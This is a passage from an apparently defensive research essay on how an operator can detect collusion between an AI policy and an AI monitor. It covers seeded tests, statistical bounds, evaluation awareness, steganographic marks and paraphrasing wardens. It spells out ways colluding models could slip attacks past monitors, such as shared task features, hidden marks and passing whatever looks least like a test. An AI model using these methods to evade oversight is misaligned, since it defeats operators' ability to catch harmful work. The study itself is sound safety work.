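Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones are much better at the closely related task of identifying which company's model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by 34 models from 11 companies. Without a list to choose from, three recent models named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They almost never identified the exact model if it had come out in 2026. They also attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's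 Kimi K3 to Claude, so a recognisable style does not always belong to one company.

A monitor may not need to identify the exact model. Knowing the company could be enough if the monitor and the policy come from the same company and the tests come from people or from a company with a different style. But Desai and colleagues tested prose, and it is unclear whether the weak results on code hold for the newest models. After Barkhordar and Thapa removed many surface differences, a trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's code from that of other models 93% to 96% of the time, so the code still contained identifying information that the models they asked were not using.

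### Why favouring one's own work is not yet collusion

A monitor that recognises its own style might also go easier on it. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also preferred those summaries more strongly. On one of the study's two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the labels showing who wrote each summary were swapped. St. Amand and colleagues also found that self-recognition training increased self-preference.

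A model may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting an independent estimate of quality from the score a model gives itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this correction is not enough. A model probably also finds it hard to judge answers to a question it got wrong, so it may pick its own wrong answer simply because it is unsure.

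To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured the difference

*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(other model's wrong answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge picks that answer over a fixed better one. If the judge is merely unsure, the difference should be about zero. When they reran four earlier studies this way, an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some of the effect survived. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 43.5% to 22.9% on a set of general instructions.

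Barkhordar and Thapa found only one clear case of self-preference in code. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's about 12 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. The preference disappeared when they removed surface features. Haiku had also favoured those features when judging code by two other models, so it seems to have favoured a style of code regardless of which model wrote it.

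Where the work appears in the conversation can matter more than its style. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of an action. The action appeared either as something the model had just done or, in a new conversation, as material from a user. Models tended to rate the same action more favourably when it looked like their own. In one setting they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

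An increase of that size would be serious. If the miss rate in the running example rose from 5% to 25%, two attacks in a row would get through one time in 16 instead of one in 400. An operator can avoid much of the increase by running each check in a fresh session and presenting the work as outside material.

Even so, a monitor with this bias is not colluding, because it may be honestly mistaken about how safe the work is. Khullar and colleagues make a similar distinction, and think the bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion. The bias also doesn't depend on whether an attack is real. If the policy writes a seeded test and the operator presents it like any other work, a biased monitor should be as lenient with the test as with an attack, so its miss rate on such tests would show the bias.

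A policy that learned the monitor was lenient toward a certain style could still exploit the bias by writing its attacks in that style, getting more of them through without any cooperation. This would be collusion only if the monitor detected the harm and passed the work anyway because of its style.

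## Testing the monitor with harmful work whose answer is known

To measure how much harmful work a monitor lets through, an operator has to give it harmful work and count the misses. Real attacks are too rare for this, and the operator may never learn about the ones the monitor misses. Seeded tests solve both problems because the operator chooses how many to run and already knows the right verdict on each.

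### How a seeded test works

The operator needs work that is known to be harmful. A person can write it, a model can write it on request, or the operator can alter good work to make it harmful. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated examples of bad behaviour from written descriptions and used them to tune monitors.

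Past misbehaviour is another source of test cases. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal settings in which its model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses low in severity. These tests are realistic because a model really did behave that way, but an operator has only as many of them as it has recorded incidents.

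To run a test, the operator picks one of the policy's ordinary tasks, sets the policy's work aside, and gives the monitor the task with the harmful work instead. The instructions and formatting must match an ordinary check, or the monitor could recognise the test from those alone. Whatever the verdict, the operator withdraws the test before it can take effect and sends the policy's real work through a fresh check.

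In each test, the monitor either flags the harmful work or misses it. If it misses 50 tests out of 1,000, the estimated miss rate is 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The operator also has to track the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless work that the monitor flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and reports both rates for each.

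If the miss rate is too high, the operator can replace the monitor, retrain it or stop the system. Another copy of the same model would probably have the same tendencies. Retraining the monitor on the tests it missed might make it honest, or might only teach it to recognize the tests. Stopping the system is the safest option but also the most expensive, so most operators would want strong evidence first.

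AI companies already test monitors in roughly this way. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both build transcripts of harmful behaviour and check whether their monitors flag them. These monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, so they can't block harmful actions. GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the results from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

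GovAI also warns that the figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The operator can work out exactly how much resemblance is needed.

### How far the two pass rates can differ

Take a single task. Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that an attack on that task takes the form *y*, and let *Q*(*y*) be the probability that a seeded test does. The *total variation distance* between attacks and tests is

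*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

where the sum covers every possible piece of work. The distance is 0 if attacks and tests have the same probabilities throughout, and 1 if they never overlap. For example, suppose harmful work on this task comes in only two forms, A and B. If attacks are 60% A and 40% B, while tests are half and half, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

Now let *s*(*y*) be the probability that the monitor passes *y*. The monitor sees only the task and the work, so *s*(*y*) is the same whether *y* is an attack or a test. The difference between the two pass rates is therefore

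Σ *s*(*y*) × [*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)]

This difference is largest when the monitor passes everything that is more likely as an attack than as a test and flags everything else. It then equals the sum of the positive values of *P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*). Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive and negative values cancel out. The positive values therefore add up to *d*, which is half the total absolute difference. The same reasoning applies with attacks and tests swapped, so their pass rates can never differ by more than *d*. In the example, a monitor that passes only form A would pass 60% of attacks and 50% of tests, and no monitor could produce a bigger gap.

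A more intelligent monitor can't get around this limit, because the limit depends only on what the monitor sees.

Under pure input collusion, attacks look just like realistic tests on the same task, so *d* is zero and the two pass rates are equal. A monitor that passes every attack on tasks with the shared feature must then pass every test on those tasks, whereas an honest monitor would pass about 5%. Even if the tests were imperfect and *d* were 0.2, the colluding monitor would still have to pass at least 80% of them.

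Output collusion is very different. If every attack carries the mark and one test in 1,000 has it by chance, as in the earlier example, the distance is at least 0.999. The monitor can then pass 100% of attacks but only about 5.1% of tests by passing everything with the mark and judging everything else honestly. If no test ever has the mark, its miss rate on tests is exactly 5%, the same as an honest monitor's.

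This limit applies to attacks and tests on the same task. If an operator spreads its tests over all tasks and looks only at the overall miss rate, input collusion is harder to detect. All the attacks fall on tasks with the feature, but only 1% of the tests do, so the monitor can pass every attack while its overall miss rate on tests stays close to 5%.

### How many tests the operator needs

In the running example, the feature appears on 1% of tasks, so the probability that *n* randomly placed tests all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. For 300 tests this is about 5%, so the operator has about a 95% chance of placing at least one test on a task with the feature.

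The operator doesn't know which test that was. On average, three of the 300 tests fall on tasks with the feature, and the monitor wrongly approves the work in all three. It also misses about 15 of the other 297 through ordinary error. The operator therefore sees about 18 misses instead of the 15 expected from an honest monitor, and chance alone often moves the count by four in either direction.

The monitor's overall miss rate is

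0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0595

To notice a rise from 5% to 5.95%, the operator needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest monitor (a one-sided 5% significance level) and wants a 90% chance of catching a colluding one (90% power). The usual approximation for the number of tests is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 1.282 × √(0.0595 × 0.9405)) / 0.0095]² ≈ 4,850

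With only 300 tests, the same rule would catch the colluding monitor about one time in five.

The frequency of the feature makes an enormous difference, as the table shows.

| Share of tasks with the feature | Tests for a 95% chance of reaching the feature | Overall miss rate | Tests needed to detect the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 30 | 14.5% | about 73 |
| 1% | about 300 | 5.95% | about 4,850 |
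| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 5.095% | about 454,000 |

When the feature is ten times rarer, the miss rate rises by only a tenth as much, and detecting the rise takes roughly a hundred times as many tests. Most of the gap between 300 and 4,850 comes from not knowing which tasks to test. An operator that suspected a particular feature could test only tasks with that feature and would need only a handful of tests.

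The last row also applies to output collusion with a mark that appears by chance in one test in 1,000, because the miss rate again rises to 5.095%. The operator has 100,000 tasks a year, so it would need to run a test on every task for more than four years. The colluders could defeat even this much testing by choosing a rarer mark.

These figures all assume the operator knows that an honest monitor misses exactly 5%. The operator can't learn this from the monitor it suspects. If an honest monitor's miss rate might be anywhere from 4% to 6%, a rate of 5.95% is within that range, and no number of random tests will show whether the monitor is honest.

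### Asking the worker to misbehave

The operator could try to make its tests more realistic by asking the policy to write them. The tests would then have the policy's usual style. But the policy would know which pieces were tests, and it might find a way to tell the monitor.

Economists have studied an arrangement much like this one. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look.

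In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to find out which answer will earn him his wage.

In the formal version, a principal employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Effort costs Friday and Robinson $1 each. The principal usually asks Friday to work but sometimes secretly asks him to shirk. Robinson is paid only if his report matches what the principal asked Friday to do. If the principal asks Friday to work 90% of the time, Robinson gets 1/0.9, or about $1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or $10, for correctly reporting shirking.

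If Robinson watches Friday and reports honestly, he expects to earn 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2. If he stays idle, he has to guess, and either guess earns him $1 on average. He also saves the $1 of effort, so he again ends up with $2. He therefore gains nothing by staying idle, and slightly larger payments would make watching better.

The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what the principal asked for. Robinson can then stay idle and still give the right answer every time, which is worth $3 to him. Friday gains too, because he can shirk when the principal asks him to work, and Robinson will report that he worked. Rahman calls the contracts' failure to withstand collusion "a notable weakness".

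The working paper offers partial answers. Friday's message is only talk, so it is still an equilibrium for Robinson to ignore it and for Friday not to send it. Rahman also gives different payments under which Friday does at least as well by misleading Robinson, but notes that nothing stops Robinson from buying the information. Adding a second worker, Saturday, would help more. The principal would sometimes pick one of the two workers at random and ask only that one to shirk, and the payments among the three would always add up to zero. Rahman writes that this arrangement makes collusion-proof incentives possible, though the working paper doesn't give the full derivation.

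These answers are less reassuring when the two parties are AI models that want the same outcome. Friday and Robinson each care about their own pay, so Friday may want to mislead Robinson or charge him for the information. A policy that shares the monitor's aims would give it an accurate message without asking for anything in return. In output collusion, that message is a mark that the policy puts in real attacks and leaves out when the operator asks for a test. Under pure input collusion, the work contains no such mark.

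Rahman's working paper also contains a result that resembles the total variation argument. If no payment or fine can exceed an amount *z*, the principal can deter a deviation only if

gain from deviating ≤ *z* × change in the probabilities of what the principal observes

The principal can deter a deviation that hardly changes those probabilities only if the deviation is worth very little. If the tests never carry the mark, output collusion doesn't change the monitor's verdicts on them. If the tests are also the operator's only evidence, the right-hand side is zero and no fine is large enough to deter the collusion.

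Adding a second monitor to watch the first doesn't necessarily help. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies a chain of guardians in which each monitors another and any two neighbours can make a corrupt deal. In this model, monitoring fails completely if there is a limit on rewards and punishments. Strulovici assumes that the guardians have no ethical motives. This may be too pessimistic for AI models, but an operator using untrusted monitoring can't rule out that the models lack such motives.

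### Whether models can tell a test from the real thing

The case against input collusion relied on realistic tests, and language models are increasingly good at noticing when they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction was meant to get a task done or to assess the model. Each transcript's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

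Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

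By a rough calculation, this level of recognition could let a colluding monitor pass many real attacks. Suppose the monitor could catch all harmful work, but the operator believes it misses 5%. The monitor can then pass 5% of the tests without raising suspicion, and it lets the most attacks through by passing whatever looks least like a test. If the scores for tests and attacks follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.76 would let it pass 26% of real attacks, and an AUROC of 0.89 would let it pass 54%. The two models would not need a feature or a mark to coordinate, because the operator's tests are unrealistic enough for the monitor to tell many real attacks from them.

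These percentages probably overstate how often a model would recognize a careful operator's tests. The benchmark's evaluations were mostly chats and short questions, while its real transcripts included a larger share of long coding sessions, so a model could often tell them apart by the kind of task. A seeded test uses a task from the real stream, so the monitor has to recognize the test from something wrong with the work itself. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well models can do that.

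The benchmark could also understate the problem. Li and colleagues assume that the models answer honestly, which they say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A colluding monitor would have reason to hide its ability to spot tests. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can examine those instead of relying on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models. In all six, a linear classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they would act on it.

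A model's written reasoning is a weaker guide to whether it recognizes a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of openly mentioning a possible test rose from 20% to 80% during training. But they also cite work in which models without step-by-step reasoning mentioned one less than 1% of the time, and still did not obviously behave as if they were unaware. If a model doesn't mention a possible test, an operator therefore shouldn't take that as a sign that the test looks real.

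Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations involving each of the six. All six judges found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. These scored 0.41 on average, against 0.53 for the GPT conversations and 0.60 for the Gemini ones, where lower scores mean more realistic. The difference remained when another model replaced up to the last nine messages. So if a different model from the policy writes the tests, they may look more or less genuine than the policy's attacks for reasons unrelated to the harm.

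### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have tested human monitors like this for many years. A system called *threat image projection* inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The security officer checking the images, called a screener, presses a button when something looks suspicious and immediately learns whether the system inserted it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

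The best data come from a European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 fictional threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years. The airport inserted an image into the scans of 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the system was measuring their performance.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on the fictional images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners' odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their image scores.

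But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of the fictional images to catch 90% of real threats, because real threats are harder to detect on average.

The most likely explanation is that some of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of the images. According to Buser and colleagues, the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. The system places an object at a random position in a random bag, which can produce combinations that no smuggler could pack.

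Nobody suspects these screeners of colluding with smugglers, so even an honest monitor can do better on tests than on real threats. An operator that found such a gap in an AI monitor would still have to work out the cause.

The screeners' scores also improved over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from skill and how much from familiarity with the test images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which left many in use for a long time. An AI monitor that starts every check in a fresh session can't become familiar with tests this way, but it could if the operator retrained it on old tests.

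The immediate feedback may also lead screeners to assume wrongly that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional image. An operator can avoid this by never telling the monitor which pieces of work were tests.

The number of tests matters at airports too. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 images per screener. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, took 481. Those numbers are for telling good screeners from weak ones, which is much easier than noticing that a screener is lenient on 1% of bags. If the operator in the running example tested at the airport's rate of 2.9%, it would run 2,900 tests a year and need about 20 months to reach 4,850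 tests. The policy would have had about 17 chances to do serious harm by then.

Covert tests are far more realistic than projected images because the item really is in the bag, but they require people to carry things through a checkpoint. In the comparison, each screener had an average of 1,072 fictional images and only 2.5 covert tests. An AI operator faces a similar choice. It can make synthetic attacks in large numbers, or it can replay real misbehaviour, which is more realistic but limited to the cases it has already found.

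## Rewriting the work or the task before the monitor reads it

Seeded tests reveal very little about output collusion because they don't carry the mark. But the operator controls everything the monitor reads, so it can alter the policy's work before each check and try to destroy the mark without knowing what the mark is.

### Wardens who alter messages

Steganography means hiding the existence of a message, not just its content. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes passive opponents, who only watch a hidden exchange, from active ones, who change its messages. Some twentieth-century postal censors were active opponents who deleted the X's from lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams.

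Futility Closet (2016) reprints a story about one such telegram from a 1917 issue of *American Printer*. A cable from Sweden to New York read "Father is dead", and a British censor changed "dead" to "deceased" on a hunch. Soon afterwards the same censor saw a question from New York, "Is father dead or deceased?" The story may be embellished, but it shows how a small change can disrupt a hidden message even when the censor doesn't know what it means. Unlike the recipient, a monitor that starts each check in a fresh session can't ask the policy what it originally wrote.

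An active warden who changes a message must leave the open text making sense. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* models the active warden as a noisy channel whose output must stay close to what the sender wrote. This restriction helps the sender. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who may make only limited changes, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds. In their scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret key. Two models that have never communicated have no agreed key, though shared habits from training might partly replace one.

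Without a key, the sender's position is much weaker. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that the number of errors needed to destroy such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A text 100 times as long therefore needs at most about ten times as many errors, so writing more doesn't make the hidden message safer. When there is no key, a warden who knows the hiding method knows as much as the receiver, but an operator who doesn't know the method may have to change far more of the text.

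### Ways to rewrite the work

The simplest approach is to have a trusted model reword the work without changing its meaning. This also replaces much of the policy's style with the trusted model's, which makes it harder for a monitor to recognize the policy's attacks by style alone.

Conversion to a standard format can be more thorough. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an active warden for a network firewall. They looked for the *minimal requisite fidelity*, a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but too low for hidden messages to survive. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was developing wardens on this principle, described their target as "extraneous or ambiguous information". Internet protocols have strict rules about what each part of a message means, so a warden can eliminate certain hidden channels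 with high assurance. Images have no such rules, so a warden can only add noise up to the point where people would object.

Computer code falls somewhere between the two. A program's behaviour is strictly defined, but countless different programs can behave the same way. No general procedure can reduce them all to one standard version, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

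The operator can also restrict the policy before it writes anything, much as the FCC did when it replaced typed bids with fixed increments. In the earlier example, a strict template that cut the number of acceptable answers from 16 to four would lower the chance that a marked piece is an attack from 14% to 4%.

The method of Hopper and colleagues also depends on the sender's freedom to choose. It requires each block of text to have a *minimum entropy* above one bit. This is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of the most likely version, so every version of a block must have a probability below one half. Highly predictable work fails that condition, although a different method might work with less entropy. Templates suit routine jobs but are little use for open-ended ones, where the operator wants the policy to find options that nobody listed in advance.

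### What a rewriter cannot add

Let *y*′ be the rewritten version of the work *y*. The rewriter sees the work but has no separate knowledge of whether the policy is attacking, so *y*′ can depend on *a* only through what it has read. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory, then gives

*I*(*a*; *y*′ | *x*) ≤ *I*(*a*; *y* | *x*)

Here *I* is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting can preserve or destroy information about whether the work is an attack, but a rewriter that doesn't know the mark can't add any.

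The same holds for the total variation distance between attacks and tests. If *R*(*y*′ | *y*) is the probability that the rewriter turns *y* into *y*′, the new distance is

*d*′ = ½ Σ | Σ *R*(*y*′ | *y*) × [*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)] | ≤ *d*

The outer sum covers the rewritten versions and the inner sum covers the originals. When the rewriter turns different originals into the same version, positive and negative differences can cancel, so the distance can shrink but never grow. Rewriting works only if the seeded tests go through the same rewriter as the policy's work. Otherwise the monitor could recognise the tests because they haven't been paraphrased.

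In the running example, suppose the mark stays readable in 20% of cases after rewriting. The monitor passes those attacks. It judges the other 80% honestly and misses 5% of them, so a marked attack passes with probability

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

With the same payoffs as before, a single attack is now worthwhile only if the penalty for detection, *C*, is below about 0.32. Five attacks in a row pass with probability 0.24⁵, or about 0.08%.

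The marks that survive are also weaker evidence of an attack. In the earlier example with the 1-in-1,000 mark, only about two of the ten attacks would still have a readable mark, so the chance that a marked piece is an attack would fall from 91% to about 67%.

The figure for five attacks assumes that the mark's survival in each attack is independent of the others. But a rewriter might treat the same mark the same way every time. If there is a 20% chance that the policy's mark is one that always survives, the chance that all five attacks pass is about 20%, roughly 250 times the figure that assumes independence. An operator therefore needs to know whether its rewriter fails occasionally on every mark or consistently on a few.

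The inequality is also limited because it measures the information in a text, not how easily a reader with limited ability can use it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that processing can increase *usable* information by making a pattern easier to find. A rewriter that removes clutter could, in principle, make a faint mark easier for the monitor to spot.

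None of this stops input collusion, because the task still shows the shared feature and the attack has no mark to remove.

### How well paraphrasing works

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on invented loan applications. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to hide one fact about the applicant in a summary, and then use that fact to decide on the loan from the summary alone. The hidden fact determined the correct decision, and a reader without it could be right only about 70% of the time. Before any rewriting, the model made the correct decision every time with all six hiding methods the researchers tried.

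An untrained copy of the same model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each method, under two instructions. With the milder instruction, accuracy stayed at 84% or higher for five of the six methods. With the stricter instruction, which was to disrupt every possible hiding place, accuracy fell to between 38% and 74% for four methods but stayed at 95% or higher for the other two.

If the reader guesses at random whenever the signal is gone, a signal that survives 20% of the time would give 60% accuracy. The running example therefore resembles one of the more successful results under the stricter instruction. An accuracy of 95% would correspond to 90% survival, in which case a marked attack would pass with probability 0.905 and rewriting would offer very little protection.

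Anwar and colleagues caution that their results show only that paraphrasing can fail. They taught the model each method from clean examples, and signals that models develop during ordinary training may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave a writer a lot of freedom. The hidden fact had one of two equally common values, whereas a mark in the running example has to be rare. A rare mark probably needs more of the original wording to survive, so paraphrasing may work better against output collusion than it did in these tests.

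In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a complete defence, including the choice of what to rewrite. They hid short messages in answers from two small open-weight models and compared clean and altered versions of 104 answers. When another small model rewrote every answer, the receiver could no longer recover the full message in 103 of 104 cases for one hiding method and in all 104 for another.

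The defence did much worse when a detector chose which answers to rewrite. For one method, rewriting all 104 answers that used it had stopped 103 messages. A detector set to limit false alarms flagged only one of those answers, so the same rewriter stopped only one message. A more sensitive setting stopped 72, but 35 of the 104 clean answers were also rewritten. An operator that can't recognise the mark should probably rewrite every answer, because the marks it most needs to remove are the ones its detector misses.

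Senders can also adapt. In a four-round trial with 48 answers, senders that switched methods after a failure delivered 12 complete messages in the last round, while senders that never changed delivered six. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Covert channels in networks can similarly adjust to get around a fixed filter. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) considers wardens that vary their behaviour in response. Random variation didn't clearly help in Dimgba and Williams's trial, where 13 messages got through instead of 12, but they tried only one random rewrite per answer in each round.

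Their main measure could make rewriting look more effective than it is. They count a message as stopped if the receiver can't recover all of it, but a colluding monitor needs only a yes or no, so part of the message might be enough. They also tested a fixed set of hiding methods, and a sender that invents new ones could get more messages through.

### What rewriting costs

An operator has to decide which version of the work to use. If it uses the original and gives the monitor only a rewritten copy, users lose no quality. But the monitor has approved a different text, and an attack in the original can get through because the rewriter dropped or accidentally repaired the harmful part in the copy. If the operator uses the rewritten version, the monitor's verdict applies to the version being used, but users get the rewriter's mistakes.

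Anwar and colleagues found many such mistakes when they had a model compare 100 summaries per hiding method with their paraphrases. The milder instruction preserved the content in 97% of cases. The stricter one damaged it in 16% of cases overall, ranging from 12% to 24% across hiding methods. Some exact amounts became vague or disappeared. In one paraphrase, an annual expense became a monthly one with the same number, making it twelve times too large.

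The errors also made bad applications look better. On 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them, a reader's overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66% after the stricter paraphrase, but the share of loans it approved when it should have rejected them rose from 33% to 41%. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to vaguer language and lost details, which removed warning signs such as high expenses.

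Suppose rewriting raised the monitor's honest miss rate by the same eight points, from 5% to 13%. A marked attack would pass with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.13, or about 0.30, which is still far below certainty. But if the monitor was honest, two attacks in a row would get through about one time in 59 instead of one in 400, so the operator would have weakened a good monitor.

Two checks would avoid most of this loss. The monitor reads the original in one session and the rewritten copy in another, and the operator stops the work if either check flags it. An honest monitor then catches at least as much harm as before, and a colluding monitor gains nothing by passing the marked original if it flags the copy. This doubles the number of checks and gives human reviewers more false alarms.

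The operator also has to trust the rewriter. A third copy of the policy might recognise the mark and deliberately keep it, or describe the harmful part in harmless terms. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the total information, not which information a dishonest rewriter keeps. A trusted rewriter will often be a weaker model. Rewriting seems easier than judging because the rewriter doesn't have to notice the harm, but it must preserve harm it may not understand. A weak model could easily "correct" a subtle flaw that the monitor would have caught. For code, the operator can compare the outputs of the original and the rewrite on the same inputs, but an attack may act only on untested inputs.

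### Hiding parts of the task

The counterpart for input collusion is to remove or reword part of the task so that the monitor doesn't see the shared feature. The policy must still get the original task, because if both models get the same reworded version, they can coordinate on whatever features remain.

Rewriting the task is harder than rewriting the work, because the monitor needs the task to judge what the policy has done. A program that deletes customer records could be an attack or exactly what the operator asked for. The operator also doesn't know which feature the models use to collude. The operator could hide everything the monitor doesn't strictly need, but someone has to decide what to hide for each task, and a detail that looks irrelevant may be what makes the work harmful.

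For example, suppose hiding details means the monitor recognises the feature on only half of the tasks that have it, but raises its honest miss rate from 5% to 15%. On tasks with the feature, an attack would pass with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.575 instead of 1. But only 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks have the feature, and on the other 99,000 the monitor would miss three times as much harmful work as before.

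Even carefully hiding part of the task from the monitor may not work, because the monitor still reads the policy's answer. A reply usually reveals a good deal about the question, and a program shows what kind of data it handles. The answer *y* depends statistically on the full task, even if the monitor sees only part of it.

In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model to summarise applications and then decide from the summary alone. The applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, and the training penalised any mention of it. The researchers then gave the summaries to the trained model and its untrained version, with nationality removed from everything else they saw. Both could predict the decision 88% of the time, compared with about 70% for the best rule based on the applicant's finances, but neither could name the nationality. The summaries carried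 information about the decision without revealing the nationality, and a reader needed no special training to use it.

The training rewarded the model for passing this information on, so ordinary work may reveal less. If a policy deliberately shaped its work to tell the monitor about a hidden feature, the operator could try to remove that signal by rewriting the work.

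## Which kind is harder to detect

Neither kind of collusion is harder to detect by every method. An operator can examine one piece of work, search a long record of work and verdicts, or change something and watch how the monitor responds. Input collusion leaves no evidence in a single piece of work, but a monitor that passes attacks on certain tasks must also pass realistic tests on those tasks, so a record of tests can expose it. Output collusion leaves evidence in the text of every attack, but an operator that doesn't know what mark to look for may find that evidence too faint or too rare to use.

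### The least a detector needs

Christian Cachin proposed the first information-theoretic model of this problem for a warden who only reads, according to *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024). The warden has to decide whether a text comes from an ordinary source or from one that hides messages. Let *C*(*y*) be the probability that ordinary work takes the form *y*, and let *S*(*y*) be the same probability for marked work. Cachin's measure of the difference is the *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

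*D* = Σ *C*(*y*) × ln[*C*(*y*) / *S*(*y*)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when marked and ordinary work have the same probability distribution.

A detector turns each text into an alarm or no alarm. The data-processing inequality applies here too, so the detector's verdicts can't diverge by more than the texts do. If the false alarm rate is α and the detection rate is β, then

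α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − β)] ≤ *D*

For 1% false alarms and 90% detection, the left-hand side is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) ≈ 2.22 nats

Suppose a subtle mark adds 0.001 nats of divergence to each piece of work. A detector that sees only one piece and keeps its false alarms to 1% can catch at most about 1.5% of marked pieces, barely more than the 1% it would catch by flagging work at random. But the divergences of independent pieces add up, so if every piece is marked, the total reaches 2.22 nats after about 2,225 pieces. A detector needs at least that many pieces, and usually more. If the mark shifts a bell-shaped score by a small, constant amount, the best possible detector needs about 6,500.

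A simpler limit uses the total variation distance. The best detector's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to 1 minus that distance, as *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) sets out. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, combines this with a standard inequality to get

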